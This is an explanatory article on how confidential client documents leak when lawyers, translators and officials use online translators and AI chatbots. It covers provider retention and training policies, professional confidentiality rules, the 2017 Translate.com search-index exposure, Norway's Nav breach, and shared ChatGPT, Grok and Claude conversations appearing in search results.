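# Leakage of confidential material through AI tools in professional services

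## How client material reaches an AI provider

Lawyers, accountants, consultants, translators and government officials work with documents that other people have entrusted to them, such as contracts, tax files, witness statements and unpublished accounts. Many of them now run these documents through online translators and AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, which translate, summarise and draft text on request. Some of this confidential material has leaked, meaning that it has reached someone not entitled to it. That may be the provider, which is the company that runs the AI model or translation service and receives the text, or an outsider, such as an opponent in a lawsuit or a stranger who finds the material through a search engine.

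Nobody has a good count of how often this happens. In August 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), saying it had seen confidential client information entered into public AI tools, among other problems. The notice followed 42 reports of potential AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). That figure also includes invented case citations, and a solicitor who pastes a contract into a chatbot rarely gives anyone a reason to report it. Outside law, *ChatGPT does not know your client* (Fatchett, 2026) describes financial planning staff who use AI to summarise meetings and draft reports to clients, mostly with good intentions and to save time.

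### From the screen to the server

Suppose a law firm partner wants a draft merger agreement translated from German into English by morning. An associate (a junior lawyer) pastes the agreement into ChatGPT on a personal account and asks for a translation.

The type of account largely determines what happens next. A public AI tool is a chatbot or translator that anyone can use on standard consumer terms, so the associate's account counts as one even if it has a monthly fee. An enterprise account is one that an organisation buys under a negotiated or business contract, with administrator controls. Both may use the same model.

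The browser encrypts the text and sends it to OpenAI's servers. Encryption protects the agreement from someone listening on the office wifi, but it ends at the provider, because the model needs the unencrypted text to translate it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lists other data that the company receives, including the user's name and contact details, internet address, browser, general location and the date and time of each request. An associate who replaced both companies' names with "Party A" and "Party B" would still have sent the agreement from an account in their own name, on a known date. For a large deal, that might be enough for a knowledgeable reader to guess the parties.

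The conversation stays on the account after the translation is done. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats on a personal account have no expiry date, even if they are archived. The retention period, which is how long a provider stores prompts, files and answers, therefore lasts until the associate deletes the chat. If the associate uploaded the agreement as a file, ChatGPT may also have saved it separately, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. A "temporary chat" does not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

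OpenAI lists four reasons why authorised staff, and contractors under confidentiality obligations, may open user content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user with a problem, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models. It logs that access and limits it to people who need it. A merger agreement is unlikely to prompt an abuse investigation, so the chance that someone at OpenAI reads this one is probably small. Still, the associate has agreed to terms that allow it, and the page that lists these reasons also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

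Training is separate from storage. Training a model on conversations adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts similar text better. The model does not store the agreement as a document, though a trained model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text, most often those that occurred there many times. OpenAI may train on consumer conversations, depending on the user's settings. By default, it does not train on content from its business products or the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Under its European policy, OpenAI uses content for improvement if training is switched on *or* if the user gives feedback. Read literally, this policy means that an associate who had opted out and then rated the translation could have made the exchange available for that use again.

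OpenAI's policy lists hosting companies, cloud services, customer support, web analytics and safety services among the vendors to which it discloses personal data, a category that includes what users type and upload. Some vendors label selected content by hand ("data annotation"). Data may be stored in the United States or elsewhere. OpenAI binds these vendors by contract, so a subcontractor that handles a client's agreement on OpenAI's instructions counts as part of the provider rather than as an outsider. In less routine cases, the policy allows for authorities to obtain content through legal process, and for OpenAI to disclose personal data to the other party during due diligence if it merges or sells a business.

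When the associate deletes the chat, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI does not delete content that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, and it keeps other content for as long as security or the law requires. In its lawsuit with the *New York Times*, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats.

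On an enterprise account the steps are the same, but the firm's agreement with OpenAI governs the content instead of the consumer privacy policy. The firm can set the retention period. Its administrators may also be able to open the associate's conversations, and some of them may not be entitled to see that client's file.

### Receiving, keeping, seeing

Discussions of "AI leaks" tend to run together three events which can happen separately.

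1. **The provider receives the material.** The text arrives on the provider's servers and the model processes it.
2. **The provider keeps or reuses it.** The text remains in storage after the reply, or goes into training, or comes before a reviewer.
3. **An outsider sees it.** Someone other than the firm, the client, and the provider with its subcontractors reads the text.

A provider can receive material without storing it. Some providers offer organisations a contract option called zero data retention, under which they do not store prompts and answers after replying, with stated exceptions. If the associate had used such an account, OpenAI would have received the whole agreement but kept none of it after replying, unless an exception applied.

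An AI provider can store client material without any outsider reading it, and this is presumably the ordinary case. For example, an agreement might stay in an associate's chat history for years without anyone outside opening it. The client has lost control of a copy, but no competitor has learned anything from it.

The third event, an outsider reading the text, happens only if something else goes wrong. The associate might create a shared link, a web address that shows a copy of the conversation to anyone who has it, and send it to the wrong person. A thief might get the account password. A service between the user and the model might expose its own stored copy, even if the model's provider kept nothing. An outsider with a valid warrant is legally entitled to read the text, so that is disclosure, not leakage.

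Judges and regulators do not always distinguish between giving material to an AI provider and making it public. In a 2026 immigration case that the SRA cites, the Upper Tribunal remarked that anyone who gives ChatGPT a client's letters has put their contents "in the public domain". This is wrong, because pasting text into ChatGPT gives it to OpenAI, and a search engine will not find it unless something else happens. The tribunal may still have been right to worry, because a lawyer can breach a duty by giving the text to the provider, before the public sees anything.

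The SRA wants firms to satisfy themselves that client data stays in a secure environment, that no unauthorised third party accesses it, that nobody trains models on it without explicit authorisation, and that nobody holds it longer than necessary. The training and storage conditions address the second of the events above, and the third-party condition mostly addresses the third. A contract with the provider can settle training and storage, but it does little about an associate who sends a link to the wrong address.

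### What professionals owe their clients

Paragraph 6.3 of the SRA's codes of conduct requires solicitors in England and Wales to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. It makes no exception for software. The SRA expects "appropriate contractual, technical and organisational safeguards" before client information goes into any AI system, but does not specify which tools are acceptable. It warns that paid tools, like free ones, may lack these safeguards.

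The American Bar Association's Model Rules bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them. Under Rule 1.6, a lawyer must not reveal information relating to the representation without the client's informed consent, unless the disclosure is impliedly authorised to carry out the work or another exception applies. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure or access. What counts as reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is (details of an unannounced merger are highly sensitive), how likely a disclosure would be without further safeguards, and what those safeguards would cost.

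In 2024, the association's ethics committee applied the rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee was particularly concerned about tools that learn from what users enter, because one client's information might appear in an answer to somebody else. The opinion requires lawyers to get the client's informed consent before entering anything about the matter into such a tool, and a boilerplate clause in the engagement letter is not enough. On that reading, the associate whose tool had training switched on needed to ask the client first.

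New York City Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6 covers a related problem, AI tools that record and summarise calls with clients, but the questions it raises for lawyers apply equally to the merger agreement: where the data will be stored and for how long, whether an opponent could obtain it through discovery (the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence), whether the tool trains on it, and whether there is a right to have it deleted. The city bar's committee concedes that the answers depend largely on the provider and concludes that lawyers should warn clients about the risk. In 2014 New York's state ethics committee had already said that a lawyer could use cloud storage that lacked reasonable protection for client secrets only with the client's informed consent. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which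 its House of Delegates approved on 31 October 2026, contain two guidelines on confidentiality and another on communication, disclosure and consent.

Other professions have similar but shorter rules. The American Institute of CPAs prohibits accountants in public practice from disclosing confidential client information without the client's specific consent, and the American Translators Association's code of ethics commits its members to keeping confidential what clients entrust to them.

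Data protection law also applies, whatever the profession. A merger agreement usually comes with schedules that contain personal data, such as the names of directors and key employees and sometimes their pay. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm must sign a data processing agreement with any company that handles personal data on its behalf before the handling begins. The associate's personal account has no such agreement. In Europe, sending the merger agreement through that account can therefore already be a breach, even if the provider deletes everything immediately. *Assessing Risk & Protecting Personal Data* (Cook, 2026) compares the European and American systems and proposes the European approach as a model for the American Bar Association's rules.

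### Why privilege depends on secrecy

Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice from a court or an opponent that would otherwise have a right to see them. It is narrower than the duty of confidentiality, which restrains the lawyer and covers practically everything the lawyer learns in the matter.

The drawback of privilege is that courts decide cases without evidence that may be relevant. The justification is that people will not speak frankly to a lawyer if their words may later come out in court. On this reasoning, a client who has already shown the communication to someone outside the relationship has given up the secrecy the rule protects, and the court may treat the privilege as waived.

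A draft of the merger agreement that has already gone to the other side is not privileged, even if both companies want to keep it from the market. The margin notes in which the partner tells the client that a warranty is weak or that a tax clause may not survive a challenge are very probably privileged. If the associate pasted the document with its comments, both the draft and the notes went to OpenAI.

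Whether giving text to an AI provider counts as showing it to an outsider, and so risks losing privilege, is unsettled. US courts have reached different conclusions about litigants who used public AI tools themselves, as the law firm Steptoe describes, partly because work product, the separate US protection for material prepared in anticipation of litigation, is harder to lose than privilege. The SRA warns that the loss of privilege may be permanent. Clients can also cause it. A lawyer who wrote to the New York State Bar Association's *Attorney Professionalism Forum* worried that an opponent might obtain the AI summaries clients make of documents and meetings.

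### Other people's secrets

When a manufacturer's engineer pastes a design into a chatbot, the company risks its own property, and it can weigh the time saved against a loss it would bear itself. A professional firm risks its client's property. An associate who uses a chatbot to translate merger documents saves a night's work, but if the merger leaks, the client's share price moves. The client cannot switch off training on the associate's account or delete the chat, and it can hardly ask OpenAI to do so if it doesn't know the account exists.

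Many corporate clients do not know whether their outside law firms use AI. *The great AI disconnect* (Warren, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Institute survey in which 68% of corporate legal professionals did not know whether their outside firms were using it. ACC Docket's *The Transparency Gap* reports a separate survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel, in which 59% did not know whether outside counsel used generative AI on their matters. Clients who do not know whether a firm uses AI cannot know which account an associate logged into. These respondents are in-house lawyers, the clients best equipped to ask, so a family with a probate dispute probably knows less.

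In a KPMG survey of 468 general counsel and senior legal leaders, reported in Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2026), 82% expect their firms to track and disclose their use of AI on client matters. According to Warren, about three quarters of respondents on both sides think the firm should raise the subject, yet most legal departments have not had the conversation. Some firms might struggle with it. Diab (2026), in *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, describes Canadian small-firm lawyers who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap but are not sure they may upload client documents at all.

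Each subcontract puts the client further from the person who enters the material into an AI tool. If the associate had sent the agreement to a translation agency, the agency might have passed it to a freelancer, who might have put it through a free translation website. The freelancer would then be two steps removed from the law firm and three from the client.

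## Translate.com: translated documents in public search results

Free translation websites exposed confidential documents years before ChatGPT existed. A well-known case is Translate.com, where visitors could paste in text and get a free machine translation. Its owner, Emerge Media, a Chicago company that had bought the domain in 2012, used other companies' translation software. Slator (2017), a translation trade publication, reported that the site ran on Microsoft Translator.

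### What a Google search turned up

In 2017, employees of Statoil, Norway's state oil company (Equinor since 2018), discovered that anyone could use Google to find text they had typed into Translate.com. When the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK reported this on 3 September, Statoil had already asked Translate.com to remove the texts.

Accounts differ on what Statoil material leaked. Quartz's *If you value your privacy, be careful with online translation tools* attributes contracts, plans for job cuts and dismissal letters to Statoil. Slator reports that an expert contacted by NRK found the job-cut plans and contracts, along with some passwords, but does not mention whose they were. SC Magazine's *When free isn't worth it* reports that Statoil told NRK no sensitive material had leaked, but also describes what looked like a message turning down a job applicant. My best guess is that the expert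 searched the whole site and that the most sensitive documents belonged to others. Statoil may also not have considered the message to the applicant sensitive, though the applicant might have.

Slator then ran a few searches of its own and found termination letters, late payment notices, a global investment bank's staff performance report, and emails about tax matters between a physician and a global pharmaceutical company. Every text it found contained full names, email addresses, phone numbers and other private details. Few of the people named are likely to have used Translate.com. The bank's employees, for instance, probably didn't know that a colleague or contractor had put their appraisals through it.

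Slator thought Google's index must contain millions of such pages, a guess based on a handful of searches. SlashGear's *Translation Website Exposes Trove Of Sensitive Documents To Public* repeated the estimate only as a possibility.

### Why the pages were public

Machine translation in the mid-2010s made many mistakes, so Translate.com asked volunteers to improve the translations of texts that customers submitted. The company made those texts public so that any volunteer could read them.

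Google's and Microsoft's search engines indexed some of the pages on Translate.com, meaning that they followed links to the pages, copied them and made them searchable. A stranger who searched for a person's name could then come across that person's termination letter without having heard of the site.

All three events from the previous section happened here. Translate.com received the text (as did Microsoft, whose engine produced the translation), kept it, and showed it to outsiders. The volunteers may well have been outsiders too. Translate.com's paid translators had to sign non-disclosure agreements, but the company has not described any such requirement for the volunteers. If they signed nothing, a client's letter leaked as soon as a volunteer opened it. A password on the volunteers' pages would have kept Google out but would not have prevented that first leak.

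Maria Burud, Translate.com's vice president of sales, told Quartz that the company had stopped using volunteers as of the third quarter of 2015 and that the Statoil documents were about two years old. The company's reason for publishing the texts was therefore gone by late 2015, but the pages stayed up for about two more years, until journalists found them.

On 11 September 2017, eight days after NRK's report, Translate.com told the website DataBreaches.net that it had removed all translations involving volunteers and would no longer save the free machine translations. The second promise implies that it had still been saving free translations in the meantime, presumably out of public view.

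An independent test weakly supports the company's account that new texts were no longer becoming public. Dissent (2017), in *Translate.com Exposes Highly Sensitive Information in Massive Privacy Breach*, describes typing a test sentence into Translate.com and then searching Google for both the English sentence and its Spanish translation. Neither had appeared by the next day, but search engines can take longer than that to list a new page.

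### How good was the company's defence?

Translate.com said it had been open with its users. In a blog post on 6 September 2017, it pointed to a notice on its old homepage: "All translations will be sent to our community to improve accuracy."

A careful reader would have learned from this notice that other people might see the text, which should have been enough reason for a lawyer or an accountant to close the page. But "our community" could easily mean staff or vetted translators, and nothing in the sentence suggests a public web page, let alone one that Google would list. According to the company's blog post, which SlashGear quotes at length, the notice was meant to tell users that the company would alert them if it could provide a better translation. It would be odd to expect users to read that description of a feature as a warning.

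In its terms and conditions, Translate.com promised reasonable measures to protect content but would not guarantee that it would never become public. It warned users that everything they submitted "might potentially be publicly accessible". Slator supposed that the company felt legally protected by this clause, and perhaps it was. But "might potentially" suggests an unlikely accident, and publication was part of how the service worked when Statoil's staff used it. The people named in the documents had also never agreed to the terms.

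A lawyer who had accepted Translate.com's terms would struggle to argue that they had made the reasonable efforts to prevent disclosure that the American Bar Association's Rule 1.6 requires, because the company had told them in writing that the text might become public.

Burud also argued that Translate.com had a private enterprise service and that companies with sensitive material should not have been using the free one. That was sound advice for 2017, but Statoil's staff may not have had the choice when they used the site. If Burud's dates are right, they pasted in their texts in about 2015. A newly hired vice president confirmed to Slator in January 2016 that Translate.com was planning to launch an enterprise website, and in September 2017 Slator could see no sign of progress.

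In its statement to DataBreaches.net, the company also denied that its free translations had been "breached". This is correct in the narrow sense that nobody had broken in, but nobody needed to, because search engines list pages they can reach. A company that runs a website can be expected to know this. *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that Norway's data protection authority made a similar point about a chatbot nine years later, when it held that Anthropic should have foreseen that shared Claude conversations could turn up in web searches. Translate.com has the weaker excuse, because Claude users choose to create a shared link, whereas its users had only asked for a translation.

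### Taking the pages down

The company offered to remove a translation if someone emailed the link to its support address. Statoil tried to have its texts removed on 31 August, but when NRK published its report on 3 September, its journalists could still find the documents with an ordinary search.

It is unclear whose fault this was. Quartz reported that Statoil asked for the removal on 31 August. According to *Machine Translation Breach Highlights Risks Associated With Online Tools*, a blog post by United Language Group, which sells translation, Translate.com told NRK that it had carried out the removal that day, yet Google still showed what looked like translated emails. A search engine can keep showing a deleted page's listing and an extract from it until it visits the page again or someone asks it to drop them. NRK may therefore have seen listings that remained after the pages were deleted,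 or Translate.com may have missed some pages.

A more basic problem with removal on request is that the victim has to find the page first. A law firm would have had to search for every client and matter that its current or former staff might have translated. Translations by freelancers would have been even harder to trace, since the firm may not know who they were. The company's later decision to delete all the volunteer translations was a far better remedy, and it could have taken that step in 2015.

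People named in a document can also try to have the search result removed. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, ordered Google to delete search results three times in 2025, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2025*. One of the three orders has a case number from 2023. Such an order removes the result from Google but leaves the page online, so anyone who has saved the link can still open it.

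### Blocking the translators

The Oslo Stock Exchange reacted to the news by blocking its employees' access to both Translate.com and Google Translate. Nobody had accused Google of publishing translations, so blocking it makes sense only if the exchange also objected to the provider receiving the text. That is a reasonable objection for a stock exchange, which holds unannounced company news.

A block would have stopped the Statoil leak if staff translated on office computers, but they would still have needed translations. A study for the Norwegian government, published on Regjeringen.no, found that use of free tools such as Google Translate and Bing Translate was fairly widespread among state employees. It estimated that state agencies spent 40 to 50 million kroner a year on translation between Norwegian and the EU languages. That figure includes the equivalent of 32 full-time in-house translators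 but excludes translation by ordinary employees. An employee with a letter in Polish and no approved tool will probably find another website or translate it on a phone.

A translator under contract to keep the text private would have worked better for Statoil. Translation software on the company's own machines would have been safer still, since no provider would have received the text.

### Nav: a breach with no public page

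Norway later had a second case, though nobody is known to have found any of the documents on Google. Many people write to Nav, the state agency that pays unemployment, sickness and other benefits, in languages other than Norwegian. Nav told them in a notice on its website that it might have used publicly available online tools to translate their documents. It had no data processing agreements with the companies behind those tools.

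Norway is outside the European Union but applies the General Data Protection Regulation, so Nav needed those agreements. Nav acknowledged that the data might not have been processed securely and lawfully, called this a breach of data protection rules, and notified Datatilsynet. It stopped using the tools and apologised. It also said that people did not need to do anything and that the matter would not affect their benefits.

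As with the associate's merger agreement, the law was broken when the text reached the provider. Nav reported no evidence that a provider had published a document or that an outsider had read one. A benefits application can contain medical certificates, family details and bank statements, and the applicant usually cannot decline to submit them. The lawful route, which Nav already uses for human interpreters, differs little from the unlawful one. Freelance interpreters must go through a checklist before they sign a data processing agreement, and a caseworker who pasted a letter into a free website skipped that step. One item on the checklist requires interpreters to keep Nav's confidential information separate from everything else on their computers.

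Nav's undated notice was online by April 2026. Nav does not specify in it when staff used the tools, which tools they used or how many people's documents were involved.

The regulator's response is also unclear. Datatilsynet's annual report lists 36 decisions in 2025 that imposed corrective measures or penalties, and none names Nav. The regulator withheld the names of six recipients, but the headings of those cases concern employees' email, camera surveillance and one person's request for their own data. If Nav reported the breach in 2025, the regulator may well have closed the file without further steps, as it did with 79% of the 3,016 breach notices it received that year. If Nav reported it in 2026, the outcome would not be in that report. The fine and orders that Datatilsynet issued against Nav in March 2024, after inspecting its data security, are a separate matter, which the European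 Data Protection Board describes in *Norwegian SA issues fine and orders to Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration* (2024).

### What a paid contract changes

Nav now uses only translation tools from suppliers with whom it has valid agreements, and sometimes professional translators. The distinction between free services that keep text and paid services that don't is not clear-cut.

After its reforms, Translate.com promised to stop saving translations made on its free service. Its enterprise service did save them, behind a password, so that clients could sign in and retrieve them. Measured by retention alone, the free version had become the more private of the two. Enterprise customers got limits on who could open the stored copies, and human translators who had signed non-disclosure agreements. Free users had an assurance that the company had given to a blogger, which it could presumably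 withdraw by changing its website.

The contract also applies to a particular product, not to everything the company sells. Nav's data processing agreement with Google is part of a business contract for Google Cloud Platform, on which Nav runs some of its software, according to *GCP Data Processor Agreement*, a page of Nav's technical documentation. Nav obtained somewhat better terms than Google's standard ones. English law governs the contract instead of US law, and Nav has 60 days instead of 30 to object to changes. The agreement would presumably cover a translation tool that Nav built on the platform. Text that a caseworker entered on the free Google Translate website would also go to Google, but the agreement would not cover it.

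A firm that has a contract with Google therefore still has to check that the contract covers the page or app staff actually use for translation, because its terms on storage and reuse don't apply to anything else.

Even a good contract protects only the text that staff put through the contracted tool. Nav wrote that it had discontinued the public translators, but did not say whether it had blocked them. Denmark's data protection authority, also called Datatilsynet, has become sceptical of relying on instructions alone. In *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), published on 1 December, it reported many breach notices about staff who had put citizens' personal data into public AI tools against their employers' rules. Most of those employers had written guidelines and tried to make staff aware of them. The regulator now wants organisations that handle a lot of personal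 data to add technical measures where possible and check that these work, for instance by logging AI use and carrying out spot checks.

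## Shared chatbot links in search results

Translate.com put its users' texts on public pages as part of its normal service. ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok keep a conversation private until the user presses a share button, which creates a link to it. Search engines have nonetheless listed hundreds of thousands of these shared conversations, and some appear to come from professional work.

The associate with the German merger agreement might share the chat so a colleague can check the translation, because sending a link is quicker than copying out forty pages. Anyone with the link can open a copy of the conversation without logging in. On Claude, the copy leaves out attached files but includes every message and answer up to when the link was created, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, so it would contain the whole translation. A ChatGPT copy can include uploaded files too,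 and opting out of training does not disable an existing link, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

### ChatGPT's "discoverable" checkbox

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT's window for sharing a conversation included a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the explanation "Allows it to be shown in web searches" beneath it. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a screenshot in which the box is unticked. According to OpenAI, a conversation became searchable only if its owner had shared it and then ticked the box.

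On 30 July 2025 Fast Company reported that thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google search results. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) gives the early count as a little over 4,500. OpenAI at first called its labelling "sufficiently clear" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*), but within days it removed the checkbox that made shared chats discoverable. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, described the feature as a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

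The count soon rose to nearly 100,000, when an anonymous researcher gave the news site 404 Media a set of conversations that Google had indexed and the researcher had copied with a program. OpenAI did not dispute the figure, which 404 Media reported in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) later reported 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. That total may include chats whose owners never ticked the box, since the archive can save any page it can open.

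Willison attributes the ticked boxes to a label that took a lot of background knowledge to understand. A user had to know that "web searches" meant Google and its competitors rather than a search within ChatGPT, and that a website can choose which of its pages search engines list. Many people also click through such windows without reading them. Hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it on Google, so a user who did think about the label might have concluded that it meant something else.

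This explains well how a member of the public could make this mistake. It is less convincing for a lawyer or an accountant, because "shown in web searches" is a much plainer warning than Translate.com's promise to send texts to "our community". Some users must also have ticked the box on purpose. OpenAI has not published how many people shared chats without ticking it, so nobody outside the company can work out how often the label misled users.

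Grok provides a rough comparison with ChatGPT because its share button had no warning or checkbox. Nolan reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, which included business details and at least one password. Forbes contacted two of the users, and neither knew their chats were public. ChatGPT had several times as many users as Grok but far fewer known listings, so its checkbox, though confusing, probably kept most shared chats out of Google.

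### Claude in July 2026

On the weekend of 25 and 26 July 2026, members of a Reddit forum about Claude found a Google search that returned a long list of shared Claude conversations, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). The search used the "site:" operator, which limits results to one website or part of one.

Estimates of how many shared Claude chats appeared in search results vary. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reports at least 200, across more than two dozen pages of results. Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo also listed them, according to the article. The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* puts the number in the thousands, a figure that comes from Reddit users. The total could therefore be anywhere from 200 up.

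Google's results also included artifacts, Anthropic's name for the documents, spreadsheets, web pages and small apps that people make with Claude and can publish at a separate address. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* reports that by the afternoon of Monday 27 July the conversations had disappeared from Google but the artifacts had not. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya could still bring up a list of artifacts on 19 August, according to its *Think before you link* (2026).

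Forbes had already found hundreds of Claude conversations in search results in 2025. Anthropic told Forbes at the time that it was blocking search engines' crawlers, the programs that visit web pages and follow their links.

### What professionals seem to have shared

Nobody has sorted these collections by profession, so the evidence consists of examples that journalists picked out.

In the ChatGPT set, 404 Media found alleged texts of non-disclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts. One user had uploaded what they said was the non-disclosure agreement that visitors to OpenAI's headquarters sign. The owner of a named business had asked ChatGPT to draft a contract. A blank template reveals nothing confidential, and the harm from a contract discussion depends on the names and figures in it, which 404 Media did not publish.

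The most alarming example comes from the Internet Archive's copies. An Italian-speaking user claimed to be the lawyer for a multinational energy group that intended to displace a small indigenous community in the Amazon and build a hydroelectric dam. The user asked how to get the lowest possible price from people who, they said, did not know what land was worth. Digital Digging presents this as a real company's strategy, but its evidence is the user's description of themselves, which a student, novelist or campaigner could have made up. The planned capacity of 15,000 megawatts is another reason for doubt, because it would make the dam bigger than Itaipú, on the border between Brazil and Paraguay, which is among the largest power stations in the world. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret. If the lawyer was genuine, the community's advisers could have read the other side's negotiating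 position.

In one of the Claude chats, a user asked whether attorneys in Kansas must report themselves when they believe they have broken an ethics rule, according to a WIRED passage that the blogger Nick Heer quotes in Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’*. It is unclear from the question whether the user was a lawyer, a law student or a client. A lawyer who asked it and then described the facts would have put both an admission and details of a client's affairs on the shared page.

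Axios saw business plans, diagrams of companies' cloud systems and clinical trial planning documents among the artifacts, but could not immediately verify who had made them or whether their information was real. In *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, Schneier (2026) lists meeting notes and a dashboard apparently built to analyse medical billing data. TechSpot describes a request to draft an unpublished blog post about a cloud security project. Mishcon de Reya warns that some of the more serious reports, which mention US Social Security numbers and apartment access codes, lack independent confirmation.

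Authorship is hard to check partly because ChatGPT's shared links don't name the person who made them by default. A client's name in the text stays visible, so a reader may be able to identify the client but not the lawyer.

### How an unguessable address becomes searchable

Anthropic points out that each shared link contains a long random string. A string of 32 random hexadecimal characters, for example, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to guess. A link can still reach a search engine without being guessed.

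1. The associate presses the share button, and the provider creates a page that opens without a login.
2. The associate sends the address to a colleague, who pastes it into a public forum to ask whether a clause reads correctly.
3. A search engine's crawler visits the forum, as it does regularly, and finds the address there.
4. The crawler opens the shared page like any other visitor and copies its text into the search engine's index.
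5. A stranger searches for the company's name, or asks for every page whose address begins with the chatbot's usual prefix, such as claude.ai/share.

The random string in a shared link offers no protection once the link appears on a public page, because nobody needs to guess the address. Since the links all start with the same prefix, one search can then list all the indexed chats.

A website can also submit a list of its addresses, called a sitemap, to search engines. Anthropic says it does not do this for shared chats, and that search engines will not index links sent in private messages. Heer objects that WIRED's report left open whether users or Anthropic had caused the listings. Forbes had spoken in 2025 to a person whose work-related Claude chat was in the results and who said they had never posted the link. The recipient may have posted it without telling them. That would fit Anthropic's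 explanation, but it would also mean a careful user can lose control of a chat through someone else's carelessness.

### "Do not open" and "do not list"

Website owners have two standard ways to restrict search engines. A robots.txt file lists the addresses on a site that crawlers should not open. A noindex instruction, placed in a page's code or in the HTTP header sent with it, asks search engines not to list that page.

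Blocking a page in robots.txt can stop a noindex instruction from working, because a crawler that obeys robots.txt never opens the page and so never sees the instruction. If the crawler finds the page's address on a forum, Google can still list the address without having read the page. Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* gives a robots.txt block as one reason a page with the instruction may still appear in results.

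Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* describes this conflict on Claude's site, which the journalist Matt Southern checked on 27 July 2026. Anthropic's robots.txt file barred all crawlers from the addresses of shared chats. The shared pages carried a header with the value "none", which Google treats as noindex plus an instruction not to follow the page's links. Southern got the same header when he imitated Google's crawler, so Anthropic was not treating Google differently. Daniel Glover, an independent IT consultant, had reported the same conflict a day earlier.

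Southern could not determine whether the header had been there before the weekend. The Decoder and other outlets reported that the pages had no noindex instruction at all, and Anthropic may have added it after the story broke. Either way, the robots.txt block was not enough to keep the addresses out of Google. In 2025, Anthropic had defended itself by saying that it blocked crawlers from its site, a measure with the same weakness.

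The robots.txt file did not mention published artifacts, so Google could open them, and The Decoder found many by adding an ordinary search term to the "site:" search. Southern did not check whether those pages carried a noindex instruction. If Google had never opened the shared chats, it could have listed their addresses but not searched their text. Mishcon de Reya advises organisations to search the web for their own name, email domain and project names. This is sensible for artifacts, but it could miss a shared chat about the organisation if Google knew only the chat's address.

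The remedy is to let the crawler load the page so that it can read the instruction not to list it. Even then, a page already in Google's results stays there until Google crawls it again, which Google says may take months. The Claude conversations disappeared from Google within a day or two, so Anthropic probably used Google's faster removal procedure.

Anthropic's current help page, *Public links for shared chats*, says that every shared chat carries a noindex instruction, but that some crawlers may ignore it. The page does not mention robots.txt. Noindex and robots.txt are both requests that a crawler can disregard, whereas requiring a login would keep out all crawlers and strangers.

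### Who was to blame?

An Anthropic spokeswoman said that the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves", and that a shared conversation is public content that other services may archive. OpenAI first took a similar position but effectively abandoned it when Stuckey conceded that the design made it easy to share conversations by accident.

Google put the responsibility on the chatbot companies. In MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*, which concerns the Claude listings of 2025, a spokesperson said that search engines do not control which pages are public and that publishers have full control over indexing. Google had itself failed to set noindex on shared pages in September 2023, when its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, offered to let "anyone with the link" see a conversation (Willison, 2023). "Full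 control" slightly overstates what publishers can do, since Google's own policy is to list addresses that a site has told it not to open.

Critics of Anthropic focus on the phrase "anyone with the link", which Claude also used. Mishcon de Reya thinks users could reasonably take it to mean the people who receive the link, and TechSpot notes that there was no clear warning about search engines. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, online in June 2026, used the same phrase and did not mention search engines either. Mishcon de Reya also calls for clear warnings and separate options for sharing a link privately and publishing a page.

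The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic's statement explains how a link's address becomes public, but not why the company was sending search engines conflicting instructions a year after the same thing had happened to it. Anthropic has since changed the design. According to its new help page, *Share a chat with specific people*, users now invite named people by email by default, and the link opens only for someone who signs in with the invited address. A user who wants a link that works for everyone has to choose that option, and the page advises treating such a link as public.

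Professionals could not rely on the old wording, "Anyone with the link", to keep a chat confidential. "Anyone" includes a colleague on the other side of the deal and whoever inherits that colleague's inbox. For a lawyer who must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access, sharing confidential material this way would have been a problem even if Google had never indexed the page.

### What unsharing removes

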